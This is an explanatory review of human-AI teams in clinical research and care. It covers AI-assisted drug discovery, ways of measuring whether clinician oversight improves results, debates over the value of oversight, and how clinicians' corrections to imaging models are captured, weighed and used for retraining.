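# Human-AI teams in clinical research and care: retraining models on clinician feedback, and whether oversight improves outcomes

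## What is a human-AI team in clinical research and care?

A human-AI team in medicine consists of people and an AI system who both contribute to the same piece of work, such as choosing a compound to test, deciding whether a patient may join a trial, reading a tissue sample or making a diagnosis. The people are mostly clinicians, though drug development also involves chemists, biologists, trial coordinators and engineers. The AI may be a predictive model, which outputs a number such as a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). It may also be a large language model (LLM), which learns from text and produces text such as a diagnosis, a plan or a clinical note. Hospitals and drug companies set up these teams because they expect people and AI to do better together than one of them would alone. Some studies compare the team with the people alone and others with the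 AI alone, and their conclusions depend heavily on that choice.

### From the laboratory to routine care

*The Drug Development Process*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), outlines laboratory and animal tests of basic safety, then trials in people, then the FDA's review of the data and its monitoring of the drug once it is on sale. Discovery, the search for a molecule worth testing, comes before these stages.

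At this stage, AI proposes molecules. An advanced example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one of the company's AI systems identified the protein to target, and another generated and refined the structure of a molecule that blocks it. In projects of this kind, researchers still choose which candidates to test, and they interpret the results. FDA's *Step 3* explains that before testing any new compound in people in the United States, the developer must send the agency its animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details and study plans.

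Finding a molecule quickly with AI does not shorten the clinical trials that follow. An earlier trial of rentosertib had 71 patients. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that over 12 weeks, patients on the 60 mg daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of forced vital capacity (the air a person can breathe out after a full breath), while patients on placebo lost 20.3. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. The next trial is due to enrol 320 patients for a year each. When Insilico Medicine (2026) announced its first dose in September, the lead investigator estimated that final approval would come three to four years after the start of that trial, under favourable conditions.

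Recruiting patients is often the worst bottleneck in a clinical trial. An AI system can do the initial screening by comparing thousands of electronic health records with the trial's entry criteria and producing a list of candidates. Research coordinators then contact the patients, check their eligibility in detail and obtain their consent (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026, *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*).

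Once a drug is on the market, its benefit depends on doctors finding the right patients. In the pathology laboratory, an AI system marks suspicious areas on a biopsy, a small sample of tissue, and a pathologist confirms or dismisses them. In the clinic, an LLM suggests possible diagnoses based on a patient's history and test results, and the doctor considers them alongside other evidence.

### Who does what

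"Human" covers several jobs in these arrangements, and the same doctor may do more than one of them.

Labelling happens before there is an AI to give advice. A pathologist marks many slides as cancer or no cancer. Engineers then train the model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its answers come close to the labels. They measure its performance on a separate set of labelled cases, the test data, because a model can fit its training cases too closely and then do badly on new ones. Under the FDA glossary's definition, test data are never shown to the algorithm during training.

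Retraining means changing a model's parameters with new data after its first training. Fine-tuning is retraining that starts from the existing parameters. Between rounds of training, a model may be locked, meaning it does not change with use. A locked LLM can still word its answer differently from one run to the next, because it chooses its words partly by chance. A doctor's corrections don't change a locked model until someone collects them, puts them into a usable form, and retrains the model on them. One such form is the preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same case, with the better one marked.

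A clinician who uses advice makes the decision and treats the AI's output as one piece of information, as an emergency physician does with a risk score. A clinician who reviews output starts with finished work, such as a draft reply to a patient, and accepts, edits or rejects it. Rejecting or modifying a recommendation is called an override. The two jobs overlap in practice, but they can lead to different mistakes because it is easier to approve a fluent draft without much thought than to write one.

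When a human reviewer and an AI model disagree, someone has to decide which is right, and that decision should not be left to the reviewer alone. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, cite a study in which generative AI extracted hospital quality measures from patients' records. In nearly half of the cases where the AI and the human abstractors disagreed, the AI was correct. A hospital that treated its staff's answers as the standard would have counted all of those cases as model errors, and retraining on them would have taught the model the staff's mistakes.

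The remaining job is to decide whether a new or retrained model goes into use, for which patients, and when to withdraw it. This requires engineers and statisticians as well as clinicians, and some products also need the regulator's permission.

### In the loop and on the loop

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person reviews or decides each case before the AI's output takes effect. For example, a nurse or doctor reviews an alert that a patient is deteriorating before anyone acts on it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, a person monitors and audits the system without reviewing every output. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of a conversational system that handles routine outreach to patients. Clinicians cannot sit in on every conversation, so the system passes those that meet preset criteria to a person, and staff review selected conversations afterwards. Oversight then depends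 on the right cases reaching a person while there is still time to correct an error.

There are two further arrangements, one on either side of these. In silent deployment, the model runs on real patients' data, but nobody caring for them sees its output. In an automated arrangement, the system does the work at scale and people resolve only the exceptions. Poursoltan and colleagues reject the idea that the four arrangements are steps toward automation, and think case-by-case review may be the right permanent arrangement for many uses.

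The FDA glossary uses "human in the loop" in another sense, for machine learning in which people's repeated input improves the model. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* uses the phrase both for radiologists who label images during development and for radiologists who correct AI-generated output before it enters the patient's record. A hospital can easily have one without the other. For example, if doctors sign off every draft from a locked model and nobody collects their edits, a person is in the loop for each patient but the model doesn't learn from their corrections.

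### Better than whom?

In a hypothetical example, clinicians working alone reach the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, an AI system alone in 85%, and clinicians who review the AI's answers in 80%. Is the team a success?

The team scores 80%, ten points higher than the unaided clinicians. This is augmentation, which means that the team does better than the clinician alone. Synergy means that the team does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. This team does not achieve it, because the AI alone scores 85%. Both terms come from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The oversight effect is the difference in results between AI output that a clinician has reviewed and the same output without review. Here it is minus five points, so the review made the results worse.

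It helps to see how that can come about. Take 100 cases and sort them by who would have been right alone. One way of filling in the numbers is this:

| Who is right alone | Cases | Team right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 14 |
| Only the clinician | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The clinicians gave the right final answer in six cases that the AI had wrong, but the wrong one in eleven that it had right. Researchers express the two middle rows as shares, called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A team that always followed whichever member was right would have scored 95. Synergy was therefore possible, because only the clinicians had ten of the cases right, but the team lost more correct answers than it gained when they departed from the AI's answers.

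If the clinicians instead score 85% alone and the AI 70%, with the team still at 80%, the oversight effect is plus ten percentage points, but the clinicians would have done better without the AI. A positive oversight effect therefore shows that reviewing the AI's output was worthwhile, but not whether the AI was worth using in the first place.

A hospital deciding whether to buy a system should look at augmentation, since its alternative is the doctors it already has. If it already has the system and is deciding whether doctors must keep checking every output, it should look at the oversight effect. Even then, a percentage is a crude guide because it counts all errors equally. Losing five points of accuracy might be acceptable if the six errors doctors corrected involved heart attacks and the eleven they introduced involved rashes.

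Evidence from many fields, including medicine, roughly follows the pattern in the invented example. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two parties by 0.35. Only 171 of the results, fewer than one in ten, came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, which is necessary to test for synergy (a team doing better than either party alone). The results also varied greatly between experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with small human checks. Still, this is better evidence than the narrative review by Olawade and colleagues, which claims that teams consistently beat both clinicians and AI but pooled no data.

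### Measuring accuracy

All of these comparisons need a reference standard, which is the answer treated as correct, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of an expert panel. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, note that standards vary widely in rigour, from diagnosis codes in the patient's chart to the consensus of a panel. A treatment plan may have no single right answer, so researchers then ask doctors to grade it against a list of criteria. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had physicians rate LLM-written second opinions on 110 published cases, then used those ratings to calibrate another LLM, which graded second opinions on 190 more. When a standard relies more on expert judgement than on a test such as a biopsy, a "correct" answer is largely one that experts approve of.

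Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test, a doctor or a model correctly identifies as having it. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. A model that flags more people as having the disease usually gains sensitivity and loses specificity. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be high even when sensitivity or specificity is low. McKinney and colleagues point out that if 5% of clinical notes document a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

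### Trial designs, and the distance from a score to a patient

Researchers randomise the use of an AI to find out what the AI itself contributes. An individually randomised trial assigns each participant, either a patient or a clinician, at random to a condition with the AI or one without it. Randomising patients creates a problem because the same doctor may treat one patient with the AI's advice and the next without it, and she will still remember what she learned from the AI.

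A cluster-randomised trial gets round this by randomly assigning whole groups, such as wards or hospitals. It needs more patients because those in the same hospital resemble each other. A thousand patients in ten hospitals therefore provide less information than a thousand randomised individually.

In a crossover trial, each clinician works both with and without the AI, in random order. Comparing each clinician with herself allows a smaller trial, but what she learns while using the AI may carry over into the period without it.

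The groups a trial compares determine what it can show. Comparing physicians who have an LLM with physicians who do not measures augmentation. Comparing an LLM alone with the same LLM with physicians reviewing its output measures the oversight effect. To test for synergy, a trial needs three groups: physicians alone, the LLM alone, and the two together.

Many controlled tests use written cases, and a better score on those does not necessarily mean better outcomes for patients. The writer of a case has already chosen which facts to include, whereas a real patient arrives with a vague complaint and someone has to work out what to ask and which tests to order. If the case was published, the LLM may also have been trained on it. Bokov and colleagues cite a study by Hager and others that used 2,400 real cases and examined diagnosis, information gathering, the reading of laboratory results and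 adherence to treatment guidelines. In that study, strong diagnostic accuracy did not guarantee adequate performance on the other tasks. A correct diagnosis also helps the patient only if it changes what happens next. It improves the LLM's score but leaves the patient no better off if the doctor would have made the same diagnosis the next morning, or if the treatment is the same either way.

Silent deployment tests a model on real patients instead of tidy cases, but it cannot show a benefit, because nobody acts on the output. Once clinicians act on it, the model's performance statistics become hard to interpret. If alerts correctly identify patients who are about to deteriorate and staff prevent the deterioration, the alerts look like false alarms in the data. As Poursoltan and colleagues explain, a useful model can therefore appear to be getting worse. Showing whether the alerts help requires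 a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians did not have them. Ideally, the comparison would measure deaths and complications, but so many other things affect these that the AI's effect is hard to isolate, so researchers often measure something more immediate, such as whether the diagnosis was correct.

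## Why involve clinicians, scientists and engineers together?

The usual argument is that clinicians seldom have the computer science and statistics to build an AI system safely, while computer scientists seldom know a medical specialty well enough to see where a model would go wrong. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Symptomatic Adverse Events in Pediatric Oncology*, a tutorial for clinicians who want to start such a team, makes roughly this argument. The argument relies on several separate claims about what each profession adds, and most of them rest on expert opinion rather than on tests comparing different kinds of team.

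### Choosing the task and weighing the errors

A model can estimate a patient's risk of cancer, but someone has to decide what to do when that risk is 5% or 20%. In *Immunotherapy*, a review of cancer treatments, Povo-Retana, Ruiz-Navarro and colleagues (2026) assign this decision to clinicians, who define what the model is for, which outcomes matter, how much risk is acceptable and what follows from a false alarm or a missed case.

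These judgements can directly determine the model's settings. Suppose doctors consider a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If p is the patient's probability of cancer, a biopsy makes sense when 19 × p is greater than 1 − p, so the cut-off is 1 in 20. If they considered the miss only four times as bad, the cut-off would rise to 1 in 5. An engineer can calculate the cut-off but isn't trained to judge how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy.

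The same kind of judgement is needed once the model is in use. Banerji, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians must participate in the development of multimodal AI*, note that a small drop in performance may be acceptable in a low-risk task, because taking the model offline could do patients more harm, but may be a reason to stop using it in a high-risk task.

This claim is hard to dispute as far as it concerns values, but there is little evidence on whether involving clinicians early produces better tools. Banerji and colleagues cite a systematic review of AI tools whose developers had sought clinicians' input. Only 22% of the studies involved clinicians throughout development, while 82% involved them at deployment. These figures show that clinicians are usually involved late, but they don't measure whether earlier involvement helps. The article by Banerji and colleagues is an opinion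 piece. A partnership between the Alan Turing Institute and the drug company Roche supported four of its seven authors, and a fifth works for Roche.

### Knowing where the data came from

The way staff collect medical data affects the data, and a model can mistake those effects for signs of disease. Banerji and colleagues give the example of front-to-back chest X-rays, which are more common in frail patients. A model could learn to treat the direction of the X-ray as a sign of illness.

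Engineers who build models to recognise tumours on microscope slides, for example, often filter out the white areas, which contain no tumour and slow down training. In a biopsy of a fatty liver, however, some white areas are fat cells, which do not take up the stain, so the same filter would delete the evidence of the disease.

Laboratory scientists do a similar job for molecular data. Povo-Retana and colleagues propose that these scientists judge whether an association is biologically plausible and contribute their knowledge of each test's limits. For instance, tissue taken at diagnosis may be a poor guide to a tumour after several rounds of treatment. Pathology laboratories also stain their slides with different intensity, so a model that seems to detect aggressive tumours may only be detecting the staining of the laboratory that handles most of them.

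Models can fail in these ways, but none of the examples compares teams with and without a biologist. A biologist may also dismiss a true association as implausible because nobody has explained it yet, and an experiment would be a better test than her opinion.

### Missing data, calibration and monitoring

Databases with many tests per patient contain too many seriously ill people. Banerji and colleagues show why with the example of two patients who come to a clinic because they have lost weight. One turns out to have cancer after blood tests, scans and a biopsy. The other has taken up exercise, and the doctor sends him home after a conversation. They also use the example to show why missing data need a statistician. If an engineer fills in the second patient's missing scan with the average result from patients who were scanned, the model will treat him as though he had been ill enough to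 need one.

Statisticians also check calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. The biopsy cut-off of 1 in 20 works only if about 5% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% have cancer.

A model can lose calibration when the patients, scanners or treatments change, so engineers have to monitor it after launch. The number of new cases they need to detect a change depends on how large a change they expect and what chance of missing it they will accept. Banerji and colleagues argue that clinicians are best placed to supply both numbers. For example, a pathologist may expect a change of about 10% because she has noticed that many more immune cells in biopsies from patients on a new drug. She would accept a much smaller chance of missing a change in the number of metastases than of missing one in healthy people's vitamin D levels.

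Clinicians, laboratory scientists and computational specialists need to understand each other to work together, so Povo-Retana and colleagues want training to go in both directions. Clinicians and laboratory scientists would learn about calibration, overfitting and bias between groups of patients. Computational specialists would learn enough about sampling and clinical work to notice when technically valid data make no clinical sense. The paper also cites FUTURE-AI, a consensus of 117 experts from 50 countries that recommends involving several disciplines throughout an AI system's life. A workshop that the FDA held with the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a public-private partnership, reached similar conclusions for drug development. CTTI's summary, *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Development*, recommends putting data scientists into development teams and keeping human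 oversight. Agreement among so many experts is some evidence for mixed teams, but most of them already work in such teams, and their agreement does not measure how well the teams perform.

Teams also have drawbacks. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models for Cancer Immunotherapy* warns that interdisciplinary work becomes a bottleneck when groups use different terms and validation standards, because they label the same data inconsistently. It recommends defined roles and handoffs, shared data dictionaries and regular review meetings.

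### Three products at one Dutch hospital

For *How do medical institutions co-create artificial intelligence solutions with commercial startups?*, Grootjans, Krainska and Rezazade Mehrizi (2025) followed a Dutch academic hospital and three start-ups from 2018 to early 2024 and collected 3,568 emails. The hospital's side included radiologists, referring physicians, IT staff, lawyers, privacy officers and an "innovation lead" who coordinated the projects.

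One start-up intended its product, which detected several diseases on chest X-rays, to sort urgent cases and write reports automatically. In a pilot with 100 cases, the hospital found accuracy problems, including missed fractures. After this and feedback from other hospitals, the company limited the product to sorting X-rays into normal and abnormal, so that radiologists could spend less time on the normal ones. The hospital tested the new version and put it into use. The partners then worked with the supplier of the hospital's image viewer to add the results to the radiologists' usual worklists. They also added a monitoring system that reads the radiologists' reports and flags disagreements with the AI.

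Grootjans and colleagues report that the product filters out 15–20% of the normal X-rays with a sensitivity of 99.8%. The hospital takes 23,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 40–50% are normal. At those rates, the product would filter out roughly 1,400 to 2,300 normal X-rays a year and wrongly sort about 25 abnormal ones as normal. Clinicians should judge whether that trade-off is acceptable, because it depends on what those 25 X-rays show.

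The pilot also shows why the team needs a statistician. Radiologists could discover missed fractures in 100 cases, but that is too few cases to establish a sensitivity of 99.8%. If 50 of the X-rays were abnormal and the AI caught every one, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%.

The other two projects went less smoothly. A radiographer at the hospital suggested a tool to measure vertebrae on X-rays of the spine, and the hospital supplied 2,500 cases for training. The partners tried the prototype on 150 cases and found accuracy problems. The start-up then moved its limited resources to other products, and the hospital was busy with the pandemic. The hospital eventually continued the work on its own. The third start-up's search tool for chest CT scans saved radiologists little work. It became a tool for detecting and measuring lung abnormalities, but only after the hospital had redesigned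 its IT systems to run software in the cloud. Radiographers also began preparing cases for it.

The study is good evidence that clinicians' feedback can change what a product is for and that the work takes years, but weak evidence that the resulting products are better for patients. It had no comparison hospital, one of its authors helped manage the radiology department and took part in the projects, and the start-ups reviewed the manuscript before publication.

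### Different errors, and someone to answer for them

A second reader is useful only if they make mistakes on different cases from the first. Olawade and colleagues expect people and AI to make different mistakes because models are good at finding patterns in large datasets, while people understand context and the individual patient.

There is some evidence that people and AI make different errors. In the study of hospital quality measures that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, the AI was right in some of the disagreements and the staff in others. Human judgement can also improve a model's predictions when it is used as an input. Povo-Retana and colleagues describe a study of 247 patients with advanced lung cancer at one centre, in which researchers predicted who would respond to immunotherapy. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who responded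 above a random patient who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. A model using scans and genetic data scored 0.76, and one that also used pathology data, including a pathologist's own score of a protein in the tumour, scored 0.80. The study was small and used past cases, and it cannot show whether the improvement came from the pathologist's skill or from the information on the slide.

Whether a team benefits from these differences depends on people knowing when to trust the AI, and controlled tests of that have given mixed results.

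The demand that someone be accountable is a different kind of claim. It is about what we owe to people who are harmed, so no experiment could prove or refute it. A hospital can discipline a doctor and a patient can sue one, but neither can do this to a model. However, this argument gets confused with the factual claim that the accountable person can catch the errors. Several AI laws now require human oversight on the assumption that this factual claim is true.

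### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks the assumption is false. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a faulty system, assign an official to oversee it, and blame the official when it goes wrong. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him saying that oversight is difficult partly because overseers are often on a tight schedule and have many cases to review. Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it adopts the system.

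He writes about government, not medicine, and a radiologist who checks an AI's reading has years of training in that task. These differences only partly answer his argument, because radiologists also have tight schedules, and how often clinicians catch an AI's errors in practice has to be measured.

Better tools can make the reviewer's task easier. Banerji and colleagues want clinicians to help design oversight tools, and they favour conformal prediction, in which the model gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer. Engineers use past cases to set the size of these sets so that, for example, 95% of them contain the right diagnosis. A set with one diagnosis indicates fairly low uncertainty, while a set with five is a sign that the doctor should look harder. The 95% rate holds only on average and only while new patients resemble the past cases, so a set with one diagnosis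 can still be wrong. The article's claim that clinicians oversee better with such sets is an opinion.

Green's objection is also much stronger against having clinicians sign off each case than against involving them more widely. The Dutch radiologists who found the missed fractures were testing a product before routine use, and the company changed what the product did instead of simply telling them to be more careful. If Green is right about oversight, that is a reason to spend more of clinicians' time on choosing and testing systems, when they can still refuse one.

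### Drug development with fewer people

The other challenge comes from people who think humans are the slow part of the team. In *From Prompt to Drug*, Zhavoronkov, Gennert and Shi (2026) imagine a scientist typing "Design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis" into an AI system. A central model would write a research plan and assign the work to specialised AI agents. Some agents would run automated laboratories to find a target protein, some would design molecules and have robots make and test them, and others would draft the clinical trials.

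They argue that moving between steps causes delays. Chemists who have found a promising compound and want to test its relatives use separate programs to search for similar molecules, rank them, order them, request tests and analyse the results. Few scientists can use all of these programs, so they wait for colleagues. The authors want to minimise human involvement because people also introduce errors and biases. As evidence of speed, they cite earlier work at Insilico Medicine, in which an AI model designed inhibitors of a protein called DDR1 in 21 days, and making and testing them took another 27.

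Zhavoronkov and colleagues work for Insilico Medicine and Eli Lilly. Insilico sells AI systems for drug discovery, so it gains if drug companies accept the article's vision. This makes the article's concessions more interesting than its predictions. They write that in their own projects, AI models generated molecules that chemists could not make, which experts had to filter out, and that manual changes sometimes improved properties such as solubility. They also accept that responsibility cannot pass to an AI system, that people must for now be able to pause or veto its decisions, and that removing human oversight entirely is neither advisable nor feasible at present.

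They also describe how errors can cascade. A wrong prediction about a protein, for example, can spoil the design of the molecule and every step after it. If a project has five steps and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Checks between steps can catch errors before they spread, and the authors want a person to do the checking where the next step affects patients or regulators.

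Before that point, much of the checking happens in the laboratory. A molecule that does not bind to its target fails in a test tube, and the developer loses some money and a few weeks. Letting AI make more decisions is therefore easier to defend in early discovery than in patient care, where clinicians may notice an error only when a patient gets worse.

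## How does a clinician's correction become training data?

Suppose an AI system outlines a bleed on a brain scan but misses part of it. A radiologist notices and redraws the outline, correcting the patient's record. But the model has not changed, so it will probably make the same mistake on similar scans. To change the model, the hospital must store the correction with the scan and the version of the model that made the error, and settle any disagreement among its experts about the right outline. Engineers then choose the cases to train on, retrain the model, test it on cases not used in training, and release the new version.

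These steps are easiest to follow in medical imaging because a corrected outline is a measurable shape. An edited clinical note is harder to compare with the original, and training on text works differently.

### Capturing the correction

The easiest way to collect feedback is with "agree" and "disagree" buttons, but this is a poor way to teach a model to draw outlines. To learn from an outline, the model needs every pixel labeled as inside or outside it. If a radiologist clicks "disagree", the engineers know the outline is wrong but not whether it is too big, too small or in the wrong place. If she redraws it, they have the right label for every pixel.

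An "agree" click is more useful because it turns the model's whole outline into a label, provided the radiologist looked at it. A missing click is hard to interpret because either the outline was right or nobody checked it.

For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about systems that read chest X-rays. The radiologists, who all used such a system daily, regarded a feedback tool as a "must-have". They wanted to mark an output as right or wrong, show where the error was and add an optional short comment. They had in mind recurring errors, such as mistaking nipple shadows or heart monitor leads for disease. The AI experts thought right-or-wrong clicks were not enough and also wanted to know the type of error and the part of the body. But they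 insisted that giving feedback must take almost no effort. One pointed out that a single extra click becomes 100 for a doctor who does the task 100 times.

The feedback that is most useful for training the model also takes doctors the longest to give, so a hospital can reasonably ask for a click on every case and a full outline on a few.

*Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects full outlines during ordinary hospital work. VIOLA-AI is a model developed at Oslo University Hospital to detect bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Staff send each scan from the hospital's image archive to a platform called NeoMedSys. About three minutes later, the archive receives either an outline of the bleed with its volume or, if the model found none, a green circle. Radiologists can open the result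 in NeoMedSys, mark false alarms and missed bleeds, and redraw poor outlines. Even in this well-organised project, staff missed many scans at the time and had to send them later.

Each stored correction needs the model's version, so that an engineer can tell whether the current model still makes the error, and a code for the patient, so that she can make sure the same person doesn't appear in both the training and the test data. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, also recommend recording a hash of each dataset, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. A team can then work out later exactly which data went into which model.

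### Measuring how wrong an outline was

The usual measure of agreement between two outlines is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of A + size of B)

The Dice score is 1 when the outlines are identical and 0 when they do not overlap at all. If the model's outline covers 100 pixels, the radiologist's covers 110 and they share 95, the score is 2 × 95 / (100 + 110), or 0.905. The model wrongly included 5 pixels and wrongly left out 15.

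The score is the same wherever those 15 pixels are. They could be a thin strip along the edge of a large bleed, which hardly matters, or a separate small bleed that the model missed. Researchers therefore also measure the distance from every point on each outline to the nearest point on the other. The longest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance, and their average is the average symmetric surface distance.

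*Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* (Ali, Oyelere and colleagues, 2025) describes HybridMS, a system that outlines the lungs on chest X-rays and uses all of these measures. It flags an outline for retraining if the Dice score is below 0.94, the Hausdorff distance is above 15 mm or the average surface distance is above 20 mm. An outline with a Dice score of 0.905 would go into the retraining set. The 20 mm limit has no effect because an average cannot be larger than the maximum, so any outline that exceeds it has already exceeded the 15 mm limit.

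Flags of this kind also have a practical problem, because nobody can calculate a Dice score against the clinician's outline until the clinician has drawn one. The score can help engineers choose which corrections to train on, but a radiologist can't use it to decide which X-rays to skip. Elsewhere in the paper, Ali and colleagues suggest that the comparison is instead with an older model's output. That would save the radiologist's time, but both models could produce the same wrong outline.

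### When experts draw different outlines

A correction is only as good as the person who made it, and experts often differ. Longo and colleagues advise measuring their agreement before training starts, using Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two radiologists each find a bleed on 10% of scans and agree on 90% of all scans. If each had picked their 10% at random, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Longo and colleagues suggest that a team set a minimum kappa, because below some level of agreement the noise in the labels limits the model's performance whatever its design.

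The problem is worse for some organs than others. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied radiotherapy for rectal cancer at a Beijing hospital, where oncologists outline the area to treat and the organs to protect. When pairs of experienced oncologists outlined the same patients by hand, their bladder outlines had an average Dice score of 0.96 with each other, but their colon outlines averaged only 0.64. A system with a threshold of 0.94 would flag most of one oncologist's colon outlines as errors when comparing them with a colleague's.

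The Beijing hospital settles such differences by seniority and discussion. A junior or mid-level oncologist draws the outline, a senior one revises it, and the department confirms it at rounds. This produces the single outline per patient that training requires, but the model will then learn the senior doctors' habits along with their knowledge.

Correcting a model's outlines cannot fix some errors, because the scans lack the information needed to avoid them. Wang and colleagues found that their model sometimes labeled a pelvic floor muscle as a diseased lymph node. The model used only CT scans, and the difference is easier to see on MRI. In such cases, an oncologist may help more by briefly explaining the error to the engineers than by correcting the outline.

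### Choosing which cases to label

Experts have limited time to label cases, so engineers want to send them the ones that will improve the model most. Choosing cases this way is called active learning. *Deep active learning for suggestive segmentation of biomedical image stacks* sets out the usual cycle. Engineers train a model on a small labelled set, use it to estimate how informative each unlabelled case would be, ask an expert to label the most informative one, and retrain. They repeat this until the model is good enough.

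The commonest way of choosing is uncertainty sampling, which picks the case the model is least sure about. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives a probability p that a scan shows a bleed, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the model is as unsure as it can be, and H is 1. At p = 0.95, H is about 0.29. A radiologist with time to label only one of these two scans should label the one at 0.5. For outlines, engineers can calculate the entropy of each pixel and average it over the image.

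This method would have picked up some of VIOLA-AI's mistakes in Oslo. Liu and colleagues show missed bleeds where the model marked the right region but gave it a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, below the cut-off of 0.5. At a probability of 0.3, the entropy is 0.88, so these scans would have been near the top of the list.

The main weakness of uncertainty sampling is that it gives low priority to cases the model gets confidently wrong, such as a bleed to which it gave a probability of 0.01. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* notes that active learning relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. One alternative is query-by-committee, which *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* lists among the classic strategies. Engineers train several models and choose the cases on which the models disagree. Another is diversity sampling, which spreads the labels over different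 kinds of case so that the expert doesn't label many nearly identical scans.

The Oslo radiologists chose cases more simply, by looking at the model's results and correcting the errors they saw. This catches errors the model was confident about, but somebody has to look at every scan, and errors the radiologists overlook never enter the training data.

The older studies collected in *Deep Active Learning Framework for Lymph Node Metastasis Prediction* vary widely in how much labelling active learning saved. One team outlined lymph nodes on ultrasound with half of the labels, and another outlined the bones of the hand as well with 43% of the labels as with all of them. A study of eye, skin and breast images needed only 25%. Bangert, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning Performance in Labeling Radiology Images Is 90% Effective*, estimated that a model learns virtually everything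 it can from a set of radiology images by training on about 10% of them, depending on the dataset.

These figures are plausible but easy to misread. In the scheme that Bangert and colleagues propose, the model labels the remaining 90% and a radiologist checks the labels, which is quicker than drawing them but still takes time. The saving also depends on how repetitive the dataset is. If most scans look alike, a small sample is enough, but a rare type of bleed that appears in three out of 10,000 scans may be missing from the sample.

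### Retraining without losing old skills

The obvious way to use a batch of corrections is to train the existing model on them, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases an old skill. A model stores everything it has learned in the same parameters. If the batch contains only thin bleeds next to the skull, training will adjust those parameters to suit thin bleeds, without penalising the model for getting worse at bleeds deep in the brain.

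The simplest remedy is to mix old cases into the new training data. Errors on the old cases then count toward the total error, so training discourages changes that help with the new cases but harm the old ones. Liu and colleagues did this by adding 40 corrected scans to the 458 scans with a bleed that they had used before, so the corrections made up only 8% of the total.

Engineers can also keep part of the model fixed during retraining. In some of their experiments, Ali and colleagues froze the part of HybridMS that converts an X-ray into numerical features and retrained only the parts that turn those features into an outline. For language models, Longo and colleagues warn that retraining every parameter on a small orthopaedic dataset carries a high risk of forgetting. One alternative they list is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number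 of added ones.

A further choice is how much weight to give each correction. HybridMS can multiply a case's contribution to the training error by

w = 1 + 2 × (1 − Dice)

A perfect outline has a weight of 1, and the outline with a Dice score of 0.905 has a weight of 1.19. The weights were meant to make the model learn most from its worst mistakes, but they made it less accurate. After one round of retraining, the Dice score on the test X-rays was 0.945 without weights and 0.935 with them. After a second round, the scores fell to 0.936 and 0.919. Ali and colleagues think the model overfitted to a small, unrepresentative set of flagged cases. A model's worst mistakes are often on blurred images or unusual anatomy, so giving them more weight can make it less accurate on ordinary patients.

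There are good reasons to doubt Ali and colleagues' main result, a rise in the average Dice score from 0.9435 to 0.9538 on 107 test X-rays. In another comparison in the paper, which pairs each X-ray's scores before and after retraining, the average Dice score fell by 0.0007 and the Hausdorff distance grew by 2.4 mm. The average Hausdorff distance after retraining was 32.6 mm, more than twice the system's limit, yet Ali and colleagues report that only about 10% of cases needed a clinician. They also seem to have retrained the model on 11 difficult X-rays from the test set.

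Even if the gain is real, clinicians' corrections may not have caused it. The "before" score is Ali and colleagues' figure for MedSAM, a general model for outlining medical images. Training MedSAM on a few hundred ordinary chest X-rays might have improved it just as much.

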